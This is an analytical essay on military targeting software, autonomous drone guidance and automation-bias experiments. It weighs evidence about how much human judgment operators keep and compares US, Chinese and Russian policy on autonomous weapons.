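Ukrainian forces use a range of software to find targets. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, claimed in 2023 that his company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Yet 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use Kropyva, an application that volunteers developed in 2014. It sends a target's coordinates to the nearest artillery battery and does the ballistic calculations. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it uncertain whether some of these Ukrainian systems involve AI or simply automate a calculation.

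Ukraine's digital minister said that another system, Griselda, delivers a piece of intelligence within 28 seconds of receiving it. That figure does not include the time a commander then takes to decide what to do, which may be much longer. Less information is available about Russia. State-controlled media have described Acacia-M, which sends battlefield data to commanders, and Bylina, which can reportedly choose, without an operator, how to suppress enemy radars and radios. Even if that description is accurate, Bylina directs jamming and does not decide whom to kill.

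Drones with autonomous final guidance are in a different category because they carry out the attack themselves. The pilot of a small attack drone normally steers it by video until it hits, but jamming often breaks the radio link near the target, and the drone misses. With autonomous guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works, and onboard software then tracks the object and steers the drone into it.

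The pilot has still chosen the target, so a drone of this kind does not fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But he can't call off the attack once the link fails. If that happens 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to reach it, and in that time a soldier may raise his hands or a civilian car may pull up alongside.

The military benefit appears to be large. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These rates measure how often attacks reach the chosen target, not whether the pilot chose correctly. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. The number of kits delivered does not show how many drones attacked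 without a link to the pilot, and no reliable public count of such attacks exists for either side. The article that SoylentNews reposted cites a CSIS finding that Russian forces struck about 300 targets a day with unmanned systems, but this total includes drones that pilots steered all the way.

A few reports describe drones that choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. If so, it would be an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But the agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and it is easier to establish from a drone's electronics what it can do than what it did on a particular flight. Nadibaidze and colleagues judged in 2024 that Russia's AI fell far short of what its officials had advertised. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations pointed in November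 to growing reports that militaries were testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but their joint statement named no cases.

Jamming is a constraint, like the speed of a missile, so the use of autonomous guidance in the final approach does not by itself show that either army thinks pilots need less control. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't cut. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it lets the pilot steer or abort until impact. The armies seem willing to use any method that gets a drone to its target, including one that keeps a human in control. A better test of their views would be whether commanders still choose autonomous guidance where a cable would work equally well.

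### The case for decision support

Some of the accidents with older weapons happened because people lacked information that somebody else had, or that their own screens did not show clearly. Software that brings this information together could help. A Maven user who sees a no-strike zone on the same map as a proposed target is less likely to overlook a hospital. Such systems can also estimate the civilian damage from different weapons. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* says commanders are interested in AI because they must absorb a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. It also warns that they need to understand the software's limits, and recommends precautions.

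Two further arguments in favour are that software can do routine work, leaving people more time to examine doubtful cases, and that it can record what an officer saw, how long she looked and what she decided. Such a record would help investigators far more than the memories of a tired crew.

The benefits depend on how a military uses the tools. If it spends the time it saves on finding more targets, each one gets no more attention than before. Based on Kochavi's figures, Israel appears to have increased the number of targets enormously, but he did not say how many analysts it added. The tools were also supposed to produce better records, but early results are poor. According to Hehir, when critics pressed the US government about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024 from strikes that had reportedly used AI, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Either the military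 did not keep the relevant records or it could not connect them to particular strikes.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

Time stamps from the software would be a good start, because they would show how long reviewers kept a target open and whether they looked at the underlying images. The share of proposals they rejected would be harder to interpret, because a low share could mean that the software was accurate or that reviewers weren't paying attention.

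Knowing which proposals the reviewers rejected would be more informative. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 50. If 45 of the rejected targets were wrong, the review has removed nearly half of the errors and only five valid targets. If only five were wrong, the reviewers have done no better than rejecting 50 at random. In both cases the rejection rate is 5 per cent and a human has approved every attack.

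An investigator would also need to compare attacks with and without the software under the same rules and against similar targets. The Somali figures don't allow this comparison because the rules changed at about the same time. Supporters of decision support would have a good case if the attacks with software did less harm to civilians and reviewers caught errors that the older process had missed. Bode's account would be much more convincing if reviewers spent less time as the lists grew and missed obvious errors, especially if their superiors knew and did not change the procedure.

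### Witnesses, companies and secrecy

Abraham's six sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since intelligence officers who reveal how their units work may face prosecution. They gave a detailed account of practices in which they had taken part. But a reader can't tell whether they worked in different units or what they could observe, so twenty seconds may have been typical of the whole army or only of one team in the worst weeks of the war.

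Companies have almost the opposite incentives. Karp gains customers by claiming a central role in Ukraine, while Palantir limits its responsibility by saying that people make every lethal decision. Both claims can be true, but neither describes what the people making those decisions do. Whitworth has claimed that the models his agency uses detect, classify and track objects at least as accurately as people do. Outsiders would need test results from realistic conditions to judge that claim.

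Governments hold most of the missing evidence. The number of American strikes that Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria is still classified, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance against Iran. Maven's role in the Barisha attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so other governments' silence about it before then cannot be read as approval.

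## What experiments show about people who check a machine's advice

Outsiders do not know how often reviewers in current wars catch a machine's mistakes. In an experiment, researchers choose which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they can count how often people notice and measure how much a supervising person changes the outcome. However, the participants are usually students or members of the public, and the targets are never real.

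### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as an officer attacking an airliner because a screen labels it a missile, and errors of omission, such as an officer ignoring a real missile because no alarm sounded. Complacency is a failure to keep checking a machine that has seemed reliable, often because other work competes for attention.

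In a 2010 review of research on automation bias and complacency, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both largely by where people direct their attention. They found that both affect experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is discouraging for a military that relies on trained supervisors, though a recent experiment with cadets gives some reason to doubt their conclusion about training.

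Better software does not necessarily make the supervisor more useful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. The same supervisor can make both mistakes, accepting wrong proposals and rejecting good ones.

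### Random advice in a simulated drone attack

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play a drone operator. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's answers were random.

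In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72 per cent before the advice and 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, which 423 people took online, participants reversed their identification in 67 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. When the robot agreed, hardly anyone changed their mind. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box persuaded people in 65 per cent of disagreements.

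Participants had no way to find out that the advice was useless, because nobody told them which answers had been correct and they could not look at the symbols again. They were also unsure of themselves, rating their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100 on average. If the robot had been right nine times out of ten, the same deference would have improved their results. The study's title refers to overtrust, but the experiments mainly show that people who cannot check an answer tend to adopt it, whether it is good or bad. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in much the same position.

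Participants did not defer completely. They were more willing to change an answer if it had been wrong, and less willing if it had identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation.

### Identifying aircraft, with the public and with cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could often check the advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either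 extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two options, so it would have contradicted them about half the time, and they probably changed their answer in a little under half of those cases. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

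Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. The curve alone cannot establish that, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given them 2.5, and a person who is guessing does no worse by taking random advice.

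In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to check the advice, cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8 per cent of the cases in which it was wrong, against 18 per cent for the comparison group. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while testing made almost no difference to how often the comparison group changed theirs.

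This is the best available evidence that future officers resist bad advice better than other people their age, but it is thin because the cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, although the gap in resisting bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public had taken the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common. The researchers suspect that West Point's training explains the result, but it could also reflect the kind of person who gets into West Point. They could not test for errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answer.

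### When people reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. These figures are probably far too high. The public's rate covers 1,592 trials, about the number of easy rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice, right or wrong (702 × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). Only about half of those trials would have contained correct advice. If 45 per cent of all the trials were counted as rejections, the count must include many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. The result therefore cannot show how often people turned good advice down, or whether cadets used it better than the public.

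The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes supplied correct altitude data but could not identify types of aircraft. The incident has been cited as a real case of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its answer, but this overstates what the system could do.

Research on other kinds of work has found mixed results on whether human oversight helps, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). In some tasks, people and software together are more accurate when the person may choose only from a set of answers the software proposes than when the person may choose freely.

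### Measuring the human share of an outcome

An error rate does not show how much of an outcome is due to the person. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure for this, taken from information theory:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

- Z is the action that the person and machine together end up taking, such as attacking or not attacking.
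- Y₁ … Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which is the uncertainty about the action before anything is known about the case. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action, and its unit is the bit.
- H(Z | …) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, concluded and selected.
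- Resp(Z) is the human share, from 0 to 1.

The idea is that if the machine's output is enough to predict the action, the person has added nothing. Any uncertainty about the action that remains once the output is known must come from the person. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the decision to an operator, the formula simplifies to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification.

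Suppose software labels half of all objects as targets, and an officer attacks 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Overall she attacks half the objects, so the uncertainty in her decisions, H(Z), is 1 bit. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits. Her share is 0.47 divided by 1, or 47 per cent. If she always followed the label, it would be zero, and if she ignored the label and tossed a coin for each object, it would be 100 per cent.

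As the coin shows, the measure's main limit is that it captures a person's influence but not whether she used it well. Douer and Meyer say it measures causal responsibility, which they distinguish from legal and moral responsibility. They regard some causal responsibility as necessary for meaningful human control.

In calculations for an ideal operator, who knows exactly how good the machine is and weighs its advice rationally, the operator's share depends mostly on detection sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from objects that resemble them. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. When it is more than three times the operator's, the share is close to zero. Even an ideal operator in that position will nearly always agree with the machine, so a small share is not necessarily a sign of bias or laziness.

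An operator's share can increase if her values differ from the designers'. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. Her share is less than 10 per cent as long as she and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake would be, but it rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if they disagree strongly, because she then has a reason to overrule the machine even though it is more sensitive than she is.

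The model also gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it, if both have the same information. But it leaves out time, which often separates the two in practice. It also assumes that the machine's abilities and the mix of objects stay constant, which is a strong assumption when an enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that an operator with almost no influence may bear the legal blame. They see a choice between removing the person and limiting the automation. Another option is to give the operator information that the machine does not have. Their own analysis supports this, since they find that people have significant influence only when they contribute something the machine cannot.

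### What a reviewer changes

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects and proposes 1,000 of them as targets, 100 of them wrongly. All the numbers in the table are invented except the human share, which is calculated from them using the formula and covers all 10,000 objects.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Valid targets rejected | Attacks approved | Wrong attacks | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
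| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0% |
| Lenient | 20 | 7 | 973 | 80 (8.2%) | 4% |
| Moderate | 50 | 50 | 900 | 50 (5.6%) | 11% |
| Strict | 80 | 200 | 720 | 20 (2.8%) | 23% |
| Better informed | 80 | 50 | 870 | 20 (2.3%) | 13% |

The lenient, moderate and strict reviewers are about equally good at telling a wrong proposal from a valid one, and differ only in how readily they reject. The moderate reviewer catches 50 errors, compared with the lenient reviewer's 20, but also rejects 43 more valid targets. The strict reviewer catches 80 errors but rejects another 150 valid targets, or five for each additional error caught. A commander who needs to hit as many targets as possible therefore has a reason to prefer the lenient reviewer, and the 80 wrong attacks that reviewer misses would all have a recorded human approval.

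The better-informed reviewer might have a second camera, or a colleague who knows the street. She prevents as many wrong attacks as the strict reviewer and mistakenly rejects a quarter as many valid targets. Yet her share of the outcome is smaller, because the formula counts mistaken rejections as influence along with correct ones. Anyone who used the human share as a target for good supervision would therefore reward the strict reviewer over the better-informed one.

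A reviewer's share also depends on which objects are counted. If only the 1,000 proposals are counted, any reviewer who rejects some of them has a share of 100 per cent, because the software gave the same answer for all 1,000. This leaves out the 9,000 objects that the software had already removed.

### Measured and felt responsibility

The same researchers tested the model on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Participants classified objects with the help of systems that varied in accuracy. The researchers compared the share of responsibility an ideal person would have had, the share they calculated from each participant's actions, and the share participants thought they had.

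In the first experiment, the calculated share was mostly close to the ideal one, except that less accurate participants with an accurate system relied on it too little and so had too large a share. This shows people rejecting good advice more clearly than the West Point figures do. Participants judged their own contribution quite accurately, and felt less responsible when the system was better and more responsible when they were better themselves.

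If this holds outside the laboratory, operators' own accounts of how much they contribute deserve some weight, including the Israeli officer's remark that he added only a stamp of approval. But an officer whose attack killed the wrong person has a reason to exaggerate or play down their part, unlike people who classify harmless objects in an experiment.

A feeling of responsibility may also be easy to produce. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, the number of actions people could choose from affected how morally responsible they judged the overseer to be, but the results for two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Having more than one option seems to be what matters. A screen with an approve button and a reject button offers two, so an officer might feel fully responsible even with very little means of judging which to press.

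### From the laboratory to war

Unlike most participants in these experiments, trained crews know their equipment and have practised with it. The West Point result suggests that training could help, but it can also make the bias worse, as it did with Patriot crews before 2003. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased individual. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the European Union's AI law, similarly notes that psychologists trace the bias to motivation, organisation and context as well as system design. Experiments on individuals at a screen leave out pressure from within the organisation, such as a superior officer who wants more targets by evening.

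High stakes could make people more careful or more likely to defer to a machine. A reviewer who fears killing a child may check again, while one who fears blame for letting an enemy escape may follow the machine's advice because that is easier to defend. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that people under stress are more inclined to trust a machine, but their task was not particularly stressful and, they say, does not resemble military procedures.

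Most of these experiments were short; the cadets at West Point took a median of 12 minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets over three months of command exercises, in which either a robot or a human adviser helped them with tasks such as validating targets. Afterwards the cadets chose how far to sacrifice civilians to save soldiers in an imaginary war, where sacrificing all the civilians led to the fewest deaths overall. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again.

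These cadets were easily swayed, but they did not simply obey. Only a few said they chose as they did because they were following the adviser, and about half of those with a robot refused to trade civilians for a lower total. One wrote that he did not "trust the morals of a computer". The study cannot show whether three months of familiarity made the adviser more persuasive, because it had no comparison group of cadets who had just met theirs. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds just from thinking about it again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so the study can measure the adviser's influence but not whether it led cadets into error.

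Time pressure is easier to reproduce. The 7 or 10 seconds in the aircraft task are close to the time that some air defence crews have, and participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. But Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to random advice most of the time, because nothing in the image showed which answer was right. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, treat both time and information as conditions of human control, and warn that a person who lacks them becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design. The reviews of about 20 seconds reported in Gaza would have given operators little time or information, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong.

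The experiments also differ from military practice in the order of events, which probably makes their results too optimistic. In the drone and aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer with a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent view. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, one of the measures that reduced overreliance in an earlier study of meal planning. This might help, but their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, and most still changed it.

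Experiments can show that a supervisor's control is weak, but not that any state considers weak control appropriate. Governments' public statements suggest that they regard uncritical acceptance of a machine's advice as a fault. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, calls on them to train personnel to mitigate automation bias. Such training aims to change the operator and can leave her decision time and display unchanged. The evidence of a norm would be much stronger if a military tested its own crews with deliberate errors, found that they missed most of them, and kept the arrangement because it considered that performance good enough.

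## Why governments accept a smaller human role, and whether officers and publics agree

Governments rarely argue that a ten-second human approval is enough, but they do explain why machines should take over more of an attack, and the wording of their policies affects how much they must leave to people. When officials call a human role "appropriate", they can mean that it works, that it is lawful, or that it is morally right. Bode's use of the word covers all three senses, but a reason that supports one may not support another. A drone that attacked every armed man in a valley might win the battle, but its use could not be lawful unless it could tell fighters from shepherds who carry rifles. People who think a machine should never choose whom to kill would object even if the drone made no mistakes.

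### The US directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), still requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

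The directive's three categories roughly match the positions in, on and out of the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons select their own targets, with or without an operator supervising. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They do not have to approve supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as those weapons attack objects and not people. A gun like the Phalanx is therefore exempt from the strictest review.

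Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, found two kinds of control in the 2012 version. Most of the control concerns design, with the military required to test hardware and software under realistic conditions and establish training and procedures. The rest is direct: a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended has to stop or request further instructions. This safeguard is useful, but it works only in situations that the designers built the weapon to recognise.

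The Pentagon's directive does not ban any type of weapon. The 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a new working group, but Breaking Defense reported no major new limits. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. The Pentagon has not directly said that it has none in use.

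The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That deadline fell on 3 September, and no new version had appeared by the end of the month, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI in *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. Trump also ordered a yearly review to keep up with advances in AI. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS.

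Annual review could strengthen or weaken human control. Officials could tighten the rules after an accident. They could also revise what counts as appropriate each year to match what the newest systems do, so that common practice becomes the standard, much as Bode's theory predicts. Congress may limit their freedom to do this, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

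The Pentagon is moving quickly to buy more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is supposed to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The Army has ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". By this standard, a system is "appropriate" if it works. The new command would have to follow the directive, which applies to every combatant command, but winning a competition on combat performance does not establish that a system's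 operators can exercise judgment.

### Judgment instead of control

American officials avoid the word "control" because they consider it misleading and too restrictive. As Firlej and Taeihagh explain, the word could suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input. The US delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little or no judgment. It added that people can put their judgment into effect through automation.

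This is a good argument, since a commander who plans carefully may exercise more judgment than an officer who approves forty strikes in an hour. It is also a problem for Bode's claim, because a government with many automated weapons was telling other states that token approval is worth very little. But a government can also use the argument to count design, testing and planning as human judgment, and so leave the operator almost nothing to do at the end.

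The word "appropriate" leaves open how much human judgment is required. In a 2018 working paper, the United States called it "a flexible term" and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. Just Security reports that American diplomats had defended the vagueness on similar grounds in 2016. They have a point, since shooting down a missile and raiding a house call for different amounts of judgment. But the flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell when an official has got it wrong. If an operator has only eight seconds to decide, her superiors can say that eight seconds of judgment was appropriate because there was no time for more, even if someone should have avoided the situation.

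The same US papers contain some of the best evidence for the norm. According to Bode and colleagues, the United States presented two existing weapons, the Phalanx and Aegis, as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. Defending the weapons in this way goes well beyond staying silent about them.

It is less clear which part of the human role the diplomats meant to praise. Aegis can operate at four levels of autonomy, and a commander chooses among them in advance for different threats and areas. The Americans may have meant this preparation rather than the few seconds in which a sailor can veto a shot. If so, they endorsed a small human role at the moment of firing on condition that people had done a lot of work beforehand, and the norm Bode describes has no such condition.

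Trump's memorandum sets a lower standard in one respect. It orders agencies to adopt only AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". An operator could meet that definition by watching a bad strike and stopping the next one, without understanding why the software chose the target. Yet Trump also accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", so the White House evidently still considers too little oversight a fault, at least in other countries.

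### The reasons governments give

The oldest reason governments accept a smaller human role is that attacks can come too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle. US policy recognizes this reason in its exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks. The case is very strong for a ship's last-ditch defensive gun, which has to fire within seconds and seldom has civilians in its line of fire at sea. The main objection is that such exceptions spread, as happened when the US Army turned to automatic mode against Scud missiles and then came to rely on it.

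The exemption covers only supervised weapons that attack objects in local defence, as the Pentagon can point out. But the 2023 revision extended it to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The need to save a crew, which justified the original exemption, does not justify this extension, because the military would lose only a machine if one of these weapons fired too late.

One reason to let a weapon finish an attack alone is that the enemy may jam its link to the operator. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost contact with its operator was not allowed to attack anything the operator had not already selected. The Pentagon was thus willing to lose the power to call off an attack but did not want the machine to choose a new target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators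 selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones could keep adjusting their course after losing the signal. If the drones had lacked that ability, Russia could have defeated them by jamming the signal.

This distinction is harder to maintain when the operator has selected a group of targets. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for them individually. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres and tell those tanks from any others. A military could restrict the drones to a small area and program them to abandon the attack if the formation had gone.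 This would respect the operator's choice, but the enemy could then escape by jamming the link and driving away.

In his memorandum, Trump lists the protection of American troops first among the benefits of military AI. A state has a duty to the people it sends to fight, and few would want a soldier to enter a building that a robot could search. This explains why a military would take soldiers off the battlefield, but not why it would remove them from decisions to use force. A pilot who steers a drone from another country is already safe, and becomes no safer if software chooses the target. Many operators, however, work close to the front, where an enemy can trace their radio signals, so a drone that needs no signal is safer for them. But a fibre-optic cable would also protect them, and would let them keep making the decision.

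Governments' claims about accuracy are the most directly relevant to the law. At the UN, the United States has argued that autonomy can help armies comply with international humanitarian law, reduce civilian harm and extend commanders' control. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons would be free of operators' errors and of the influence of operators' moral beliefs. Most people would consider removing that moral influence a disadvantage, at least when the operator believes she should not shoot.

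Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and a fellow of the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, has made the case for accuracy more carefully than either government. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) points out that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact. The usual reason for keeping the person is safety, and that reason disappears if tests show that the weapon is safer without one. This seems right if the aim is to avoid mistakes, but a government that relies on this argument should publish the test results.

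Precision also does not help if someone chooses the wrong target. On 14 July 2022 Russia fired what it called "high-precision" missiles at the Ukrainian city of Vinnytsia and claimed to have hit a meeting of military officials. Bode and colleagues report that the missiles struck a residential area and killed more than 20 civilians.

Davidovic also describes how good test results may conceal a problem. Suppose that software identifies legitimate targets better than people do, but testers keep rejecting its answer when the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. Testers do better when the screen leaves out the misleading object, so the developers remove it. The weapon is now more accurate on average, and the operator is more likely to accept the software's answer. But if the object is ever a real school bus, the operator won't see it. Someone who cares only about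 average accuracy will accept this, but anyone who wants a person there to catch unusual cases will have lost the main benefit of having one, even though the weapon still officially has a human in the loop.

Governments give less prominence to a shortage of people, though it lies behind much of their interest in swarms. An army that needs a pilot for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has pilots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West and Strasiser, in a memo of 30 November 2026, described the new command's mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The American weapons company Anduril advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator".

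An operator who supervises twenty drones has only 15 seconds for each decision if four of them find a target in the same minute. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision when one of the company's Altius drones finds a target, so one person can supervise several drones and still approve each attack. That works as long as she is allowed to make the drones wait, but commanders who bought the swarm to overwhelm an enemy may not want the delay.

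Fear of rivals appears in nearly every American text. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel justified investment in new technology by pointing to Chinese and Russian modernisation, and Trump's memorandum makes the same argument about AI. The strongest version of the argument is that one side's restraint might not be matched, because outsiders could not see whether a rival's drones still needed human permission to attack. The objection is that each government treats the others' preparations as a reason for its own, so all end up with weapons they would have preferred nobody had.

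Fear of rivals can lead states to different policies. Chinese officials worry about a technologically superior United States, and Bode and colleagues think this is largely why China supports some kind of ban on autonomous weapons. The same worry about rivals has led the United States to oppose one. Even if a state must have autonomous weapons because its enemies do, it can still decide how much time and information to give the people who use them.

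| Reason | It works | It is lawful | It is morally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and numbers | Strong support against missiles | Only if the weapon can tell its targets apart | Some support, when lives depend on a fast defence |
| Jamming | Strong support | Only if the target and its surroundings are unlikely to change after the link fails | Little support |
| Protecting troops | Support where operators are in danger | Little support, since attackers must still spare civilians | Some support, from a state's duty to its soldiers |
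| Accuracy | Support if tests confirm it | The most direct support | Support for people who judge by results, but not for those who object to machines choosing whom to kill |
| Shortage of people | Strong support | None | None |
| Fear of rivals | Support for having the weapons | None | Only if defeat would be the greater wrong |

Most of the reasons for accepting a small human role support the view that it works. The accuracy argument goes furthest towards showing that it is lawful or right, but it depends on evidence that the public mostly lacks. Governments that rely on the other reasons may well regard reduced control as a drawback they have to accept.

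### How national policies differ

The United States, China and Russia all want to develop autonomous weapons, and all say they accept some form of human control, but they disagree about whether the world needs new law. In the early UN meetings, American delegates were fairly willing to discuss the weapons' dangers. According to Bode and colleagues, they increasingly stressed the opportunities as competition with China and Russia grew. That trend continued in September 2026, when Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist" scheme for controlling AI.

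China supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but would apply it to very few of them. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, they work without any human control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they learn to do more than people expect. If a weapon must have all five, adding a reliable off switch would exempt it, and commanders are unlikely to want a weapon without one. In a 2022 working paper, China described some autonomous weapons as acceptable, provided that people can suspend them at any time and that they comply with the law.

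This comes close to Bode's norm, because the person has to be able to intervene but China did not specify how much time or understanding they need. But a government can propose a narrow ban without thinking that everything the ban permits is good practice. China may also have wanted a text that would embarrass the United States without restricting its own programmes. It has published no national law against autonomous weapons, and its delegates showed little urgency about a treaty in the meetings that Bode's team attended. Chinese companies make loitering munitions that can reportedly identify and locate targets by themselves.

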